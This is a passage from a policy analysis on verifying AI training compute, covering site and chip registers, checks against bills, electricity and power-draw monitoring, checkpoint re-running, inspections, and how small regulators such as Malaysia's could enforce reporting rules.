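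The alternative is to ask whoever owns a large computing site to register it, whatever chips it contains. Executive Order 14110 (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 118-75*) required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The rule applied to clusters with fast networking and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, counting only machines in a single data centre.

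The Commerce Department's proposal of September 2024 kept the capacity threshold but raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). The department relied on the Defense Production Act. According to the Federal Register notice, the act also lets the government inspect premises and take sworn testimony, so it can investigate even when a register is based on the owners' own figures.

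The order's threshold equals the combined peak speed of 100,000 GPUs like those the hypothetical developer rented. The developer's two sites have a combined peak speed of 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 4% of the threshold. Neither site would have appeared in the register unless the cloud company had at least 97,000 more such GPUs in the same building. Yet the developer's model exceeded the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

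The order's definition had other weaknesses:

- It did not specify a number format. A site with 60,000 of these GPUs has a peak of 6 × 10¹⁹ at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10²⁰ at 8 bits, so its owner could have argued that it was exempt.
- It counted each data centre separately. A company with 120,000 chips could have put half of them in a second building and registered neither.
- It made network speed part of the test. An owner could have stayed out of the register by installing slower connections, though this would have made large training runs less efficient.

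A new rule can fix all three problems. It can define capacity as dense 16-bit speed, taken from the same public table that developers use for their reports, and add together the capacity of sites that one company owns or uses as one system. It can also have companies report network speed without making it a condition for registration.

### How low the threshold should be

Training runs can already be split between sites, as Google did when it trained its Gemini models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart describe how 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one site with 100,000. They suggest a government determined to break an agreement would accept a 30% increase in cost. Each of the 20 sites would be at 5% of the order's threshold, and Scher and Thiergart think that threshold is probably too high.

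A simple way to choose a lower figure is to ask which sites could train a model above the reporting threshold on their own within about a year. At 40% utilisation, a site would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and ten times as much for 10²⁶. Rounded up, the site thresholds would be 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

| Site threshold | GPUs needed, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations | Most sites there could have been worldwide in late 2025 | Do the two hypothetical sites appear? |
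|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 3 days | 180 | No |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 29 days | 1,800 | No |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 289 days | 18,000 | Yes |

The numbers of sites are upper limits, calculated as if owners had divided all 18 million H100-equivalents into sites exactly at the threshold. The largest companies actually have sites many times that size. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, so everyone else together could have had at most about 5,200 sites of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The limits will have roughly tripled by now if growth has continued.

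A threshold of 10¹⁸ operations per second would put some universities and public research centres on the register. It would cover every exascale supercomputer, since "exascale" refers to that speed. Many of these machines are used mainly for weather, physics or chemistry. Some smaller ones would also qualify, because supercomputer speeds are reported in 64-bit arithmetic and the accelerators are often much faster at 16 bits.

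That would be a heavy burden if registration brought inspections or security duties, but a university knows how many accelerators it has bought and could fill in a short form once a year. Sites above 10¹⁹ could file every six months and keep detailed inventories. A laboratory that only rents computing would not have to register. The rule should count only accelerators. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres goes to work other than AI, so a register based on a building's size or power supply would include many irrelevant sites.

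This is how the hypothetical developer might register its own site:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner and operator | The developer |
| Location | Address in Finland |
| Accelerators | 2,000 of the other vendor's chips |
| Total capacity, dense, 16-bit | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Fastest network connection between machines | Speed in Gbit/s |
| Other sites used for the same jobs | The cloud company's site in Finland |
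| Customers with more than half of the capacity | None |

The entry limits what the developer can claim about these chips. In 60 days, the chips could have performed at most 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations with 16-bit numbers. The developer reported 1.8 × 10²⁴, so it could have left out at most 3.4 × 10²⁴. A site register cannot narrow that range because it does not record what the machines did.

### The inventories of approved foreign data centres

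The United States already runs a small register of this kind for data centres abroad. Since October 2024, the Commerce Department has been able to approve foreign data centres as "validated end users", which can then receive advanced American chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The rule in the Federal Register requires an applicant to list its current and potential customers and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Its government also has to give assurances about how the centre will use the technology. Approval can come with further conditions, such as a limit on the computing power the centre sells to certain countries.

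Approved centres report every six months. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the reports cover the current inventory of chips and other items received under the programme, when they arrived, who received them and how the centre uses its computing. The programme's guidelines were still in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, in July 2026.

Most of this information is available for any chip, so another government could copy the form. But the duty applies only to owners who want American hardware. A data centre full of Ascend chips has no reason to apply, and one that can get its chips another way can avoid the reviews. The programme also sends a list of customers to a foreign government, which a national register would not have to do.

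A national register covers only sites within the country's reach. Outsiders can estimate capacity elsewhere from chip sales. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing at just over 5%, but this estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any computing the companies rent abroad.

### Registering individual chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. They argue that a government could hide a site with 5,000 chips fairly easily, whereas fewer than 20 factories make the relevant advanced chips. A register could start at the factory, recording each chip's serial number, model and first buyer. Every later owner would report when it sold, moved or scrapped the chip.

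Registering each chip is much more work than registering sites. Epoch AI's figures add up to about 20.7 million accelerators sold in less than four years. Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia's chips reach customers through server builders, a few large distributors and a wide network of resellers in many countries. One unreported sale makes a chip's entry wrong. American export records don't solve this, because they show how many chips a company has shipped to a buyer over time, not how many the buyer still has.

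Serial numbers are also easy to fake when they are only printed on a label. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server builder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the scheme allegedly used non-working copies of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left. They advise inspectors to check that equipment works and look for signs of tampering with the labels.

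Scher and Thiergart accept that registering data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where owners are less likely to hide whole sites. A reasonable compromise is for owners to report only how many chips of each type they have and keep the serial numbers on file. The authority could ask for these numbers when it inspects a site or investigates a theft. A treaty between rivals would need the full register, starting at the factories, because a missing chip could be part of a hidden cluster.

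### The five tests applied to registers

Site registers can be used more widely than any other kind of report, because an owner can count A100s, TPUs, Ascend chips or gaming cards in the same way.

Most owners already have most of the information needed to register capacity in their purchase records and equipment databases. Some do not, since general American export rules do not require a buyer to keep an inventory log. A register of individual chips would need new records at every resale.

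An outside inspector can visit a registered site and count the machines, which is easier than checking utilisation months after a run. Finding an unregistered site is much harder, especially if it has only a few thousand chips.

The entries don't describe how a model works, and no foreign company has to supply a key. Because the entries show where valuable and possibly vulnerable equipment is, the authority should keep exact addresses confidential. Some sites also run classified government systems. A country might register those sites with its own security agency and give other countries only a national total.

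A few officials could manage a national register of several hundred sites, because most entries would change little between reports. Inspections would take more staff, and a register of millions of individual chips would need a permanent organisation to follow every sale.

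## Checking reports against outside evidence

A site register can't show how the developer used its own 2,000 chips, so an authority needs other evidence to check the figure the developer declared for them.

Officials have to test whether declared figures are right and, separately, find training runs that nobody declared. They can compare a declared run's dates, sites and chip numbers with other records, but for an undeclared run they first have to work out where to look.

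*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of evidence that could serve both tasks: functions built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, but only the layers that rely on people are close to ready.

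The table covers methods that need no signature from the chip.

| Method | Task | What it measures | Who can use it | Error | Does it depend on the chip's maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two estimates compared | Declared figure | Agreement between chip records and the model's design | Authority, with the developer's data | Honest estimates differ by up to a factor of 2 | Only for peak speed |
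| Cloud bill | Declared figure | Chip-hours | Authority, through the host | Small for hours, about a factor of 3 for operations | Only for peak speed |
| Electricity records | Both | Energy used by chips and cooling | Site owner, utility or authority | About a factor of 5 for operations | Only for power and speed ratings |
| Compute accounting | Both, at known sites | Chip-hours that nobody has explained | Authority with access to the site's records | Depends on the assumed utilisation | Only for peak speed |
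| Re-running samples | Declared figure | Whether the recorded steps produce the recorded model | Auditor with the model, code and data | Unmeasured for the largest runs | Works best on the same type of chip |
| Inspection | Both | Chips present on the day | Authority or approved auditor | Unmeasured | No |
| Satellite images | Undeclared runs | Large cooling equipment | Anyone who can buy images | Poor below about 10 MW | No |
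| Whistleblowers | Both | What employees know | Authority | Unmeasured | No |

### Comparing the developer's two estimates

The easiest check is to compare the estimate based on chip records with the one based on the model's design. In the JRC study, Heim and co-authors would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that the developer had broken the rules.

A factor of ten is too wide a margin for deciding when to ask a first question. Suppose the hypothetical developer had reported a total of 2 × 10²⁴ operations from its chip records. That is less than a fifth of the true 1.07 × 10²⁵ and far below the EU threshold, but a correct estimate from the model's design would still have been within a factor of ten of the reported total. An authority could instead ask for an explanation whenever the two estimates differ by more than a factor of 1.4, the typical difference in the JRC study's comparison.

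Both estimates come from the developer, so a developer could pass the check by falsifying them consistently. Heim and co-authors suggest that the authority also make its own estimate, for example from the model's test scores. Using test scores requires only access to the model, so it could also reveal a large unreported model. But these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, as noted earlier, and the authority can't make them for a model that the developer keeps to itself.

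### What bills and electricity records add

The cloud company's bill for pre-training confirms the chip-hours. In that time, the 3,000 GPUs could have performed at most 1.56 × 10²⁵ operations. Utilisation is usually 20% to 60%, so the bill is consistent with any total from 3.1 × 10²⁴ to 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

An EU authority may also struggle to get the bill, because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Heim and co-authors suggest that developers voluntarily ask their hosts for the records and submit them as proof.

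Electricity use, which EU providers already have to document, is a separate source of evidence. If each rented GPU draws 1.4 kW, including its share of server and cooling power, 3,000 of them use about 6 GWh in 60 days.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives figures to test the assumed 1.4 kW per GPU. An H100 server is rated at about 1.28 kW per GPU but uses about 1 kW in practice, and cooling adds another 30% to 110%. The total is therefore between 1.3 and 2.1 kW per GPU, which puts 1.4 kW near the low end. The 60-day run could normally have used 5.6 to 9.1 GWh.

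Working backwards from energy to operations is much less precise. A meter reading of 6 GWh could mean 2.9 million chip-hours at a site with inefficient cooling or 4.7 million at a site with efficient cooling. Combining this range with the range for utilisation gives an estimate of between 2.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

### Reconciling the hypothetical run

An official checking the pre-training lines on the developer's form could use limits like these. The 5% margin for the bill is a judgement, and the other limits follow from the ranges above.

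| Evidence | Expected | Normal | Worth a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | 4.32 million chip-hours | Up to 5% more or less, for repairs and spare machines | More than 4.5 million |
| Utilisation of the GPUs | 40% | 20% to 60% | Anything outside that range |
| Operation counters on the GPUs | 6.2 × 10²⁴ to 8.3 × 10²⁴ | Up to a third above the declared figure | More than 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Estimate from the model's design, for both types of chip | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.12 × 10²⁵ | Anything outside that range |
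| Electricity for the GPUs | 6 GWh | 5.6 to 9.1 GWh | Anything outside that range |

The counters' readings can exceed the declared figure by a third because they include repeated forward passes, which the rule doesn't count. An official who didn't know this might accuse an honest developer of hiding 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

An official would have reason to question a bill for 5.4 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the extra 1.08 million hours are enough for 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding these would raise the model's total to 1.23 × 10²⁵, above the range the developer gave on its form. The developer might reply that it used those hours for failed experiments, which don't count in the EU. The official could then ask for the job records.

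These checks also help with the developer's own chips, which have no cloud bill. If the model's design implies 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations and the GPUs account for 6.2 × 10²⁴, the other 2,000 accelerators should account for about 1.8 × 10²⁴, which matches the figure on the form. This estimate is only as reliable as the developer's parameter and token counts.

Outside evidence would not catch smaller lies. Suppose the developer reported 30% utilisation for the GPUs during pre-training instead of 40%. Its total would fall to 9.2 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold, but its bill and electricity use would stay the same. The estimate from the model's design would be only 1.24 times the reported figure for pre-training, which is within the normal range. Outside records can therefore reveal errors of a factor of two or more, but they can't show whether a model this close to a threshold is above or below it.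 For such a model, the authority would need the original utilisation logs, a sample of the work to re-run, or a witness.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, the authority calculates how many chip-hours a site could have supplied, then subtracts every declared use to find how many are unexplained. According to Scher and Thiergart, the goal is for the owner to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation.

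This is how the hypothetical developer might account for its own 2,000 chips between 1 January and 25 May:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available | 6.96 million |
| Pre-training | 2.88 million |
| Serving users | 3.10 million |
| Experiments | 0.60 million |
| Maintenance and idle time | 0.20 million |
| Unexplained | 0.18 million |

At 35% utilisation, the unexplained hours are enough for about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, which is 1% of the model's total and too little to matter.

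Chip-hours are an imprecise measure of work because the amount done in one chip-hour varies widely. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%. They describe three ways to deal with this, each of which can fail.

The authority can estimate how many hours declared work should have taken by assuming it ran efficiently. If it assumed 50% utilisation for pre-training at the developer's site, it would accept only 2.02 million of the 2.88 million hours. The other 0.86 million would look suspicious, even though the developer had only been less efficient than the authority assumed. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed utilisation on what similar projects achieve, and helping operators who fall short.

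It can also estimate the operations that the chips executed and limit how much repeated work it accepts. Allowing none would force developers to train less efficiently. The remaining option is to check whether each job has the power or network pattern that its declared type should produce. This would help verify the 3.1 million hours declared as serving users, if the patterns are reliable enough.

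### How reliable power measurements are

Ansari reported in April 2026 that no published study gave a false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Two studies have since provided partial answers.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training runs from the regular rise and fall in a site's power use. This pattern occurs because, in a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second. In five-minute recordings, the method found at least 96% of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

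A day has 288 such recordings, so an authority that acted on each one separately would get almost three false alarms a day from an innocent site. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the recordings from a whole day, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The strongest disguise they tried still escaped detection in 13% of day-long tests, though in a small experiment it nearly doubled the computing needed for training.

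All the power recordings were simulated, because the researchers had no measurements from a working data centre. Regular batches of user requests and a chip's own power management can produce a similar rhythm, so the false alarm rate at a real site is still unknown. The method also needs at least two readings a second, while an ordinary smart meter takes one every 15 minutes or every hour.

Real measurements exist only on a much smaller scale. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current a GPU drew and compared it with recordings of the declared work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of one kind of hidden training, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held and each of the 3,000 rented GPUs had its own sensor, an official would receive about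 340 false alarms an hour. The monitor can also miss hidden training without any warning if the operator tampers with the recording of the declared work.

Detecting training would not help much with the hypothetical developer, which has already declared that it was training. The authority needs to know how much training it did. Total energy is a weak guide to that if the operator cheats, because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the chip's settings and the numbers being multiplied.

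Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these effects on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, an inspector with a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. For the 3,000 GPUs, that would be 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost three times the declared amount. The figure fell to 5.9%, or 9.2 × 10²³ operations, when the inspector could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted several other restrictions. The percentages might differ for newer chips.

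### Re-running samples of the work

Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters partway through training. An auditor can take one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps on the same data and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

Checking a random sample is much cheaper than repeating the whole run. Suppose the developer divides pre-training into 1,000 segments and has falsified 50 of them. An auditor who re-runs 60 segments chosen at random has about a 96% chance of including at least one false segment. Re-running 60 segments takes 6% of the original computing, or 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $600,000 at the price used earlier. The developer must hand over a fixed record of all the checkpoints before it learns which segments the auditor will choose.

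When an auditor re-runs a segment of a training run, the result may not exactly match the reported one, even if the report is honest. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same calculation can give slightly different results on different GPUs. The auditor therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes dividing the difference between the two results by the distance the parameters moved during the segment. The auditor first re-runs segments of their own training run, where nobody has cheated, and sets the limit somewhat above the largest difference found.

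Another solution is to design training so that it can be repeated exactly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model published with its data and a checkpoint from every 100 steps. Anyone can re-run any step on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs or Apple chips and get an identical result, so checks don't depend on one maker's hardware. However, the model's main calculations ran several times slower than with standard software, and developers are unlikely to accept that for a large commercial run unless the law requires it.

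Re-running the declared training steps can test whether they produced the model, but not whether the developer trained a second model on other chips. A developer could also leave out early training by presenting a partly trained model as the starting point. Baker and colleagues would therefore require a starting point and a data order that the auditor can confirm were random. Researchers have tested these safeguards only to a limited extent, and a random data order is impossible in some reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own examples.

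The auditor also needs the model, the code and the data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart say re-running between rival states would require a data centre that both sides trust, and none exists. Within one country, an authority could reserve re-running for disputed cases and send its auditor to the developer's premises.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

An undeclared training run still needs chips, a building and electricity. Spreading training over many sites weakens any method that looks for individual sites. People have also allegedly deceived inspectors in at least one case.

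Satellite images work best for the largest sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports a test in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below that size. A 10 MW site holds about 10,000 H100s and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1 MW, the equipment resembles what hospitals and hotels use. At 1.4 kW per GPU, the hypothetical cloud site draws only 4.2 MW, so a satellite search would probably miss it. Satellites are therefore a reasonable check on a register that starts at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s but not on one that starts at 10¹⁸.

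Sales records cover smaller owners too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to cut the number of unlinked chips to around a million. That would still be a lot, since 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month.

Within its own territory, a government can also use electricity records. AI sites run day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they close. Parshall found such steady use in only 6 of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kW, though these were not a representative sample. If that share held for all 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 false leads. A computer model of the American building stock gives an estimate of only about eight. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but British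 Columbia's power company used similar methods to cut electricity theft, mostly by cannabis growers, by more than 80%.

Records can't identify every site, so Parshall also calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding part of a hidden run within two years. In the hardest case considered, the United States would need about 6,700 inspections a year to detect a run of 10²⁶ operations and 40,000 to detect one of 10²⁵. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year. Random searches for runs just above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore be unrealistic for most governments.

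Inspections make more sense at sites the authority already knows about. Avellar and Grunewald rate them as highly effective for confirming where chips are. Inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the owner's inventory. Video inspections cost less but are easier to manipulate. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners, at short notice, to send back particular chips. Nobody has yet tried this for export controls. These methods establish which chips an owner has, but the authority needs other evidence to learn how those chips were used.

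Employees may know whether a compute report is accurate. A large AI project involves hundreds of people, and others work for the cloud company, the builders and the chip suppliers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, with awards set at 10% to 30% of the fines that resulted from their information. The EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblowing may fail to expose a violation if few people know about it and all of them are loyal.

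They also propose regular private interviews, so that meeting an official doesn't mark anyone out as an informant. An interviewer could show an engineer the company's declaration and ask whether it is correct. In the example where the developer reported 30% utilisation instead of 40%, the engineer who ran the job would know the real figure.

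## Running the rule in countries with small regulators

Interviewing engineers, inspecting sites and re-running training all take skilled staff, and most countries have few officials who could do any of it. AI computing is also unevenly spread across countries, so one small regulator may have dozens of large sites to supervise while another has none.

### Where the computing and the regulators are

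According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three things that people often confuse: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, who owns the data centres, and who made the chips. It covers nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), and that the 132 with AI accelerators were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training. The count leaves out smaller clouds and companies' private clusters, so a country missing from it could still have a site worth registering.

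Foreign companies often own the data centres. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft have opened or announced cloud regions in both Malaysia and Indonesia, and Google has done so in Indonesia. American and Chinese law can compel companies from those countries to hand over data wherever they store it. The US government may therefore be able to get records from an American-owned data centre in Jakarta more easily than the Indonesian regulator can.

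Even the best-funded authorities are short of people. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had 585 funded positions in 2024 and no long-term workforce plan, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Torres (2026) reports in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* that the bureau asked for $450 million for 2027, nearly double the $235 million it got for 2026. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the bureau's head, told Congress that the money would raise enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that a single export control officer currently covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

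The EU AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office, when it had about 125 staff, still lacked a head for the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A small country that pays civil-service salaries will have even more trouble hiring these specialists.

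### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia required exporters to report chips leaving the country before it had good records of chips coming in. In July 2025, under American pressure, it began requiring permits to export or transship advanced AI chips of American origin. Exporters must notify the government at least 30 days in advance.

Customs officers have since made at least two large seizures. In June 2026 they stopped 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, which were described as "computer components" in the paperwork (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026; the headline value is in Singapore dollars). A second shipment, in October, was falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

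The trade that officers missed was probably much larger. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and most of the period came before the permit rule. Even a very small office could repeat this check every year, because it needs only trade statistics.

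The United States then tightened its own rules. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company is American. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now also needs a licence to use these chips to provide "significant" cloud computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

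In the same month, the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related firms. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion of imports between 2022 and 2025. Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to do business with any of the seven firms. But on 1 December its trade minister asked parliament how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of the importers.

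Malaysia could collect much of this information itself. If all 117 projects filed the short site form twice a year and an official spent an hour on each form, the work would take one person about six weeks a year. Importers could report the type and number of chips they brought in and who first bought them. A smuggler would lie on these forms, and the paperwork for both seized shipments was false. But officials could subtract the registered chips from the declared imports and ask honest importers where the rest had gone. Reports on large cloud customers would also give the ministry some way to check whether operators had obeyed its instruction about the seven firms.

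### What three kinds of country can run

Malaysia has large data centres, but its regulator lacks the records to supervise them. The country should start with a register of data centre sites, because the machines are on its territory and their owners can't easily move them.

A country whose companies rent computing abroad has the opposite problem. If the hypothetical developer were based in such a country and rented all its chips in Finland, its home authority would have power over the developer but not over the host. The authority could still require the developer to submit its form and a copy of its cloud bill.

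If a country has almost no AI computing, its regulator only needs to know when that is about to change. A site of 1,000 GPUs draws 1.4 MW at 1.4 kW per GPU, and whoever builds it has to ask the electricity company for a connection. The company could forward any data centre request of that size to the regulator.

The staffing figures below are rough judgements. The one for inspections assumes that two people spend three days on each visit, including the paperwork.

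| Duty | Staff | Large sites, weak regulator | Firms rent abroad | Almost no AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive developers' forms | Part of one job | Yes | Yes, the main duty | Yes, if anyone has to file |
| Keep a site register | 1 or 2 | Yes, the main duty | Few or no sites | Notice of planned sites only |
| Receive cloud reports on customers | 1 or 2 | Yes | No, the hosts are abroad | No |
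| Compare forms with bills and electricity use | 1 or 2 engineers | Yes | Bills only, from the developer | Not needed yet |
| Inspect 100 known sites a year | About 3 | Yes, perhaps with private auditors | Nothing to inspect | Borrowed inspectors, if a site appears |
| Re-run training or verify chip signatures | Specialists | Borrowed | Borrowed | Not needed yet |

Three inspectors is not many, even for a small ministry. The harder jobs are those in the last row and searching for unregistered sites.

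### Private auditors

Governments can also make companies pay for inspectors. Grunewald describes a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, under which importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor accredited by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise a firm that didn't carry it out. Auditors would visit data centres at random, count the servers and examine a few closely.

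Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if the auditors have to fly in, although Grunewald calls it an upper bound because firms would look for cheaper methods. At the same rate, a country with 100,000 chips would need seven inspections a month and pay about $250,000 a year.

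The bureau would need 6 to 14 staff to run the programme. Most small regulators could not spare that many, but they could accept firms that a larger state or a regional body had accredited.

Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Grunewald would even let chip manufacturers apply to be auditors, so Nvidia could end up inspecting its own customers. Good evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors had routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and their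 factories cut pollution.

A compute rule can copy all of this. Registered sites would pay a fee into a fund. The authority would choose the auditor and have its own staff repeat about one audit visit in 20. For 117 sites, that is about six repeat visits a year.

Honest auditors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald report that one defendant in the alleged smuggling scheme involving fake servers posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. They advise inspectors to get, in advance, the names and credentials of everyone who will meet them. Private firms are a reasonable choice for counting machines, but public officials are a better choice for checks that require access to a developer's model or data, because an audit firm may also work for the developer's competitors.

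### Shared offices and shared software

The EU AI Office is already a shared regulator, supervising general-purpose models for 27 countries. If those countries divided its safety unit equally, each would get one or two people. Brazil and Argentina have shared a nuclear inspectorate since 1991, with each country's inspectors checking the other's plants.

A regional office in Southeast Asia could employ specialists that its members need only occasionally. It could also see more of a smuggling route than any one member can, since the blacklisted firms operated in several countries. But these countries compete for data centres, and a government hoping to attract one has a reason to keep the shared office weak. Members would also have to trust the office with the addresses of their sites. They could begin by sharing only the specialists, with each government keeping its own register.

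Software is easier to share. Dozens of countries already use goAML, a United Nations program for receiving and analysing banks' reports of suspicious transactions. A similar program for compute reports could contain the table of peak speeds, recheck the arithmetic on each form and flag large differences. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform for American export controls. It would compare companies' submissions with licences and shipping records and list the customers for whom a report was missing. They also think language models could do much of the document review.

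A mistake in the shared software's table would affect every country at once. An intruder could also get the location of every registered site, so each country should keep its own data and take only the program and the table from the shared source. If officials use a language model to review forms, they should not rely only on one made by a company that files them.

### Starting above a size and relying on others

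A government can also reduce the work by raising the threshold for sites from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, though the register would then miss sites like the hypothetical developer's. Developers could choose countries with higher thresholds. If the law set the threshold at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for the first two years and then lowered it on a fixed date, a new office would have time to learn and the gap would not be permanent.

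Avellar and Grunewald suggest a trigger based on purchases, such as a customer buying more than a set number of restricted chips within 12 months. Sellers would have to identify those customers, and some would prefer not to, so the platform would also need the shipping records.

Relying on another country's checks costs almost nothing. The new American rule requires exporters to report shipments that use the exclusion for American buyers, so the US government will soon have part of the list that Malaysia wants. But it collects this information to keep chips away from China, and may not share it or ask the questions that matter to Malaysia. The other country can also stop checking, and a government that had relied on American cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 would have lost them in January 2025. A country should keep at least its own list of sites, whatever it gets from abroad.

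### Dormant duties in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that states don't use it for weapons. In 1974, it began offering a "small quantities protocol" to states with little nuclear material and none in a reactor or similar facility. The protocol suspended most of a state's reporting duties and the agency's routine inspections. About 100 states have had one.

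The original small quantities protocol suspended too many safeguards requirements. A state didn't have to give the IAEA a first inventory of its nuclear material, so the agency couldn't easily confirm that the state qualified. A state building a reactor also didn't have to provide the design until six months before nuclear material arrived. In 2005 the IAEA's board revised the standard text to require states to declare their material, report a decision to build a nuclear facility as soon as they make it, and accept inspections. A state that already plans such a facility can't have a protocol.

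But each state had to agree to the change, and some kept the old terms for many years. Saudi Arabia was building a research reactor under the original protocol, which it did not ask to end until 2024.

A light version of compute reporting should therefore include the three later duties from the start. A country with almost no AI computing would state each year that it has no site above the threshold, give notice of any planned site, and allow a visit if asked. The notice has to come early, because a data centre can be ready much sooner than a reactor. The hypothetical developer finished pre-training 60 days after it started, so a yearly statement alone could miss the whole run. The electricity company's report of a connection request would usually arrive well before the chips.

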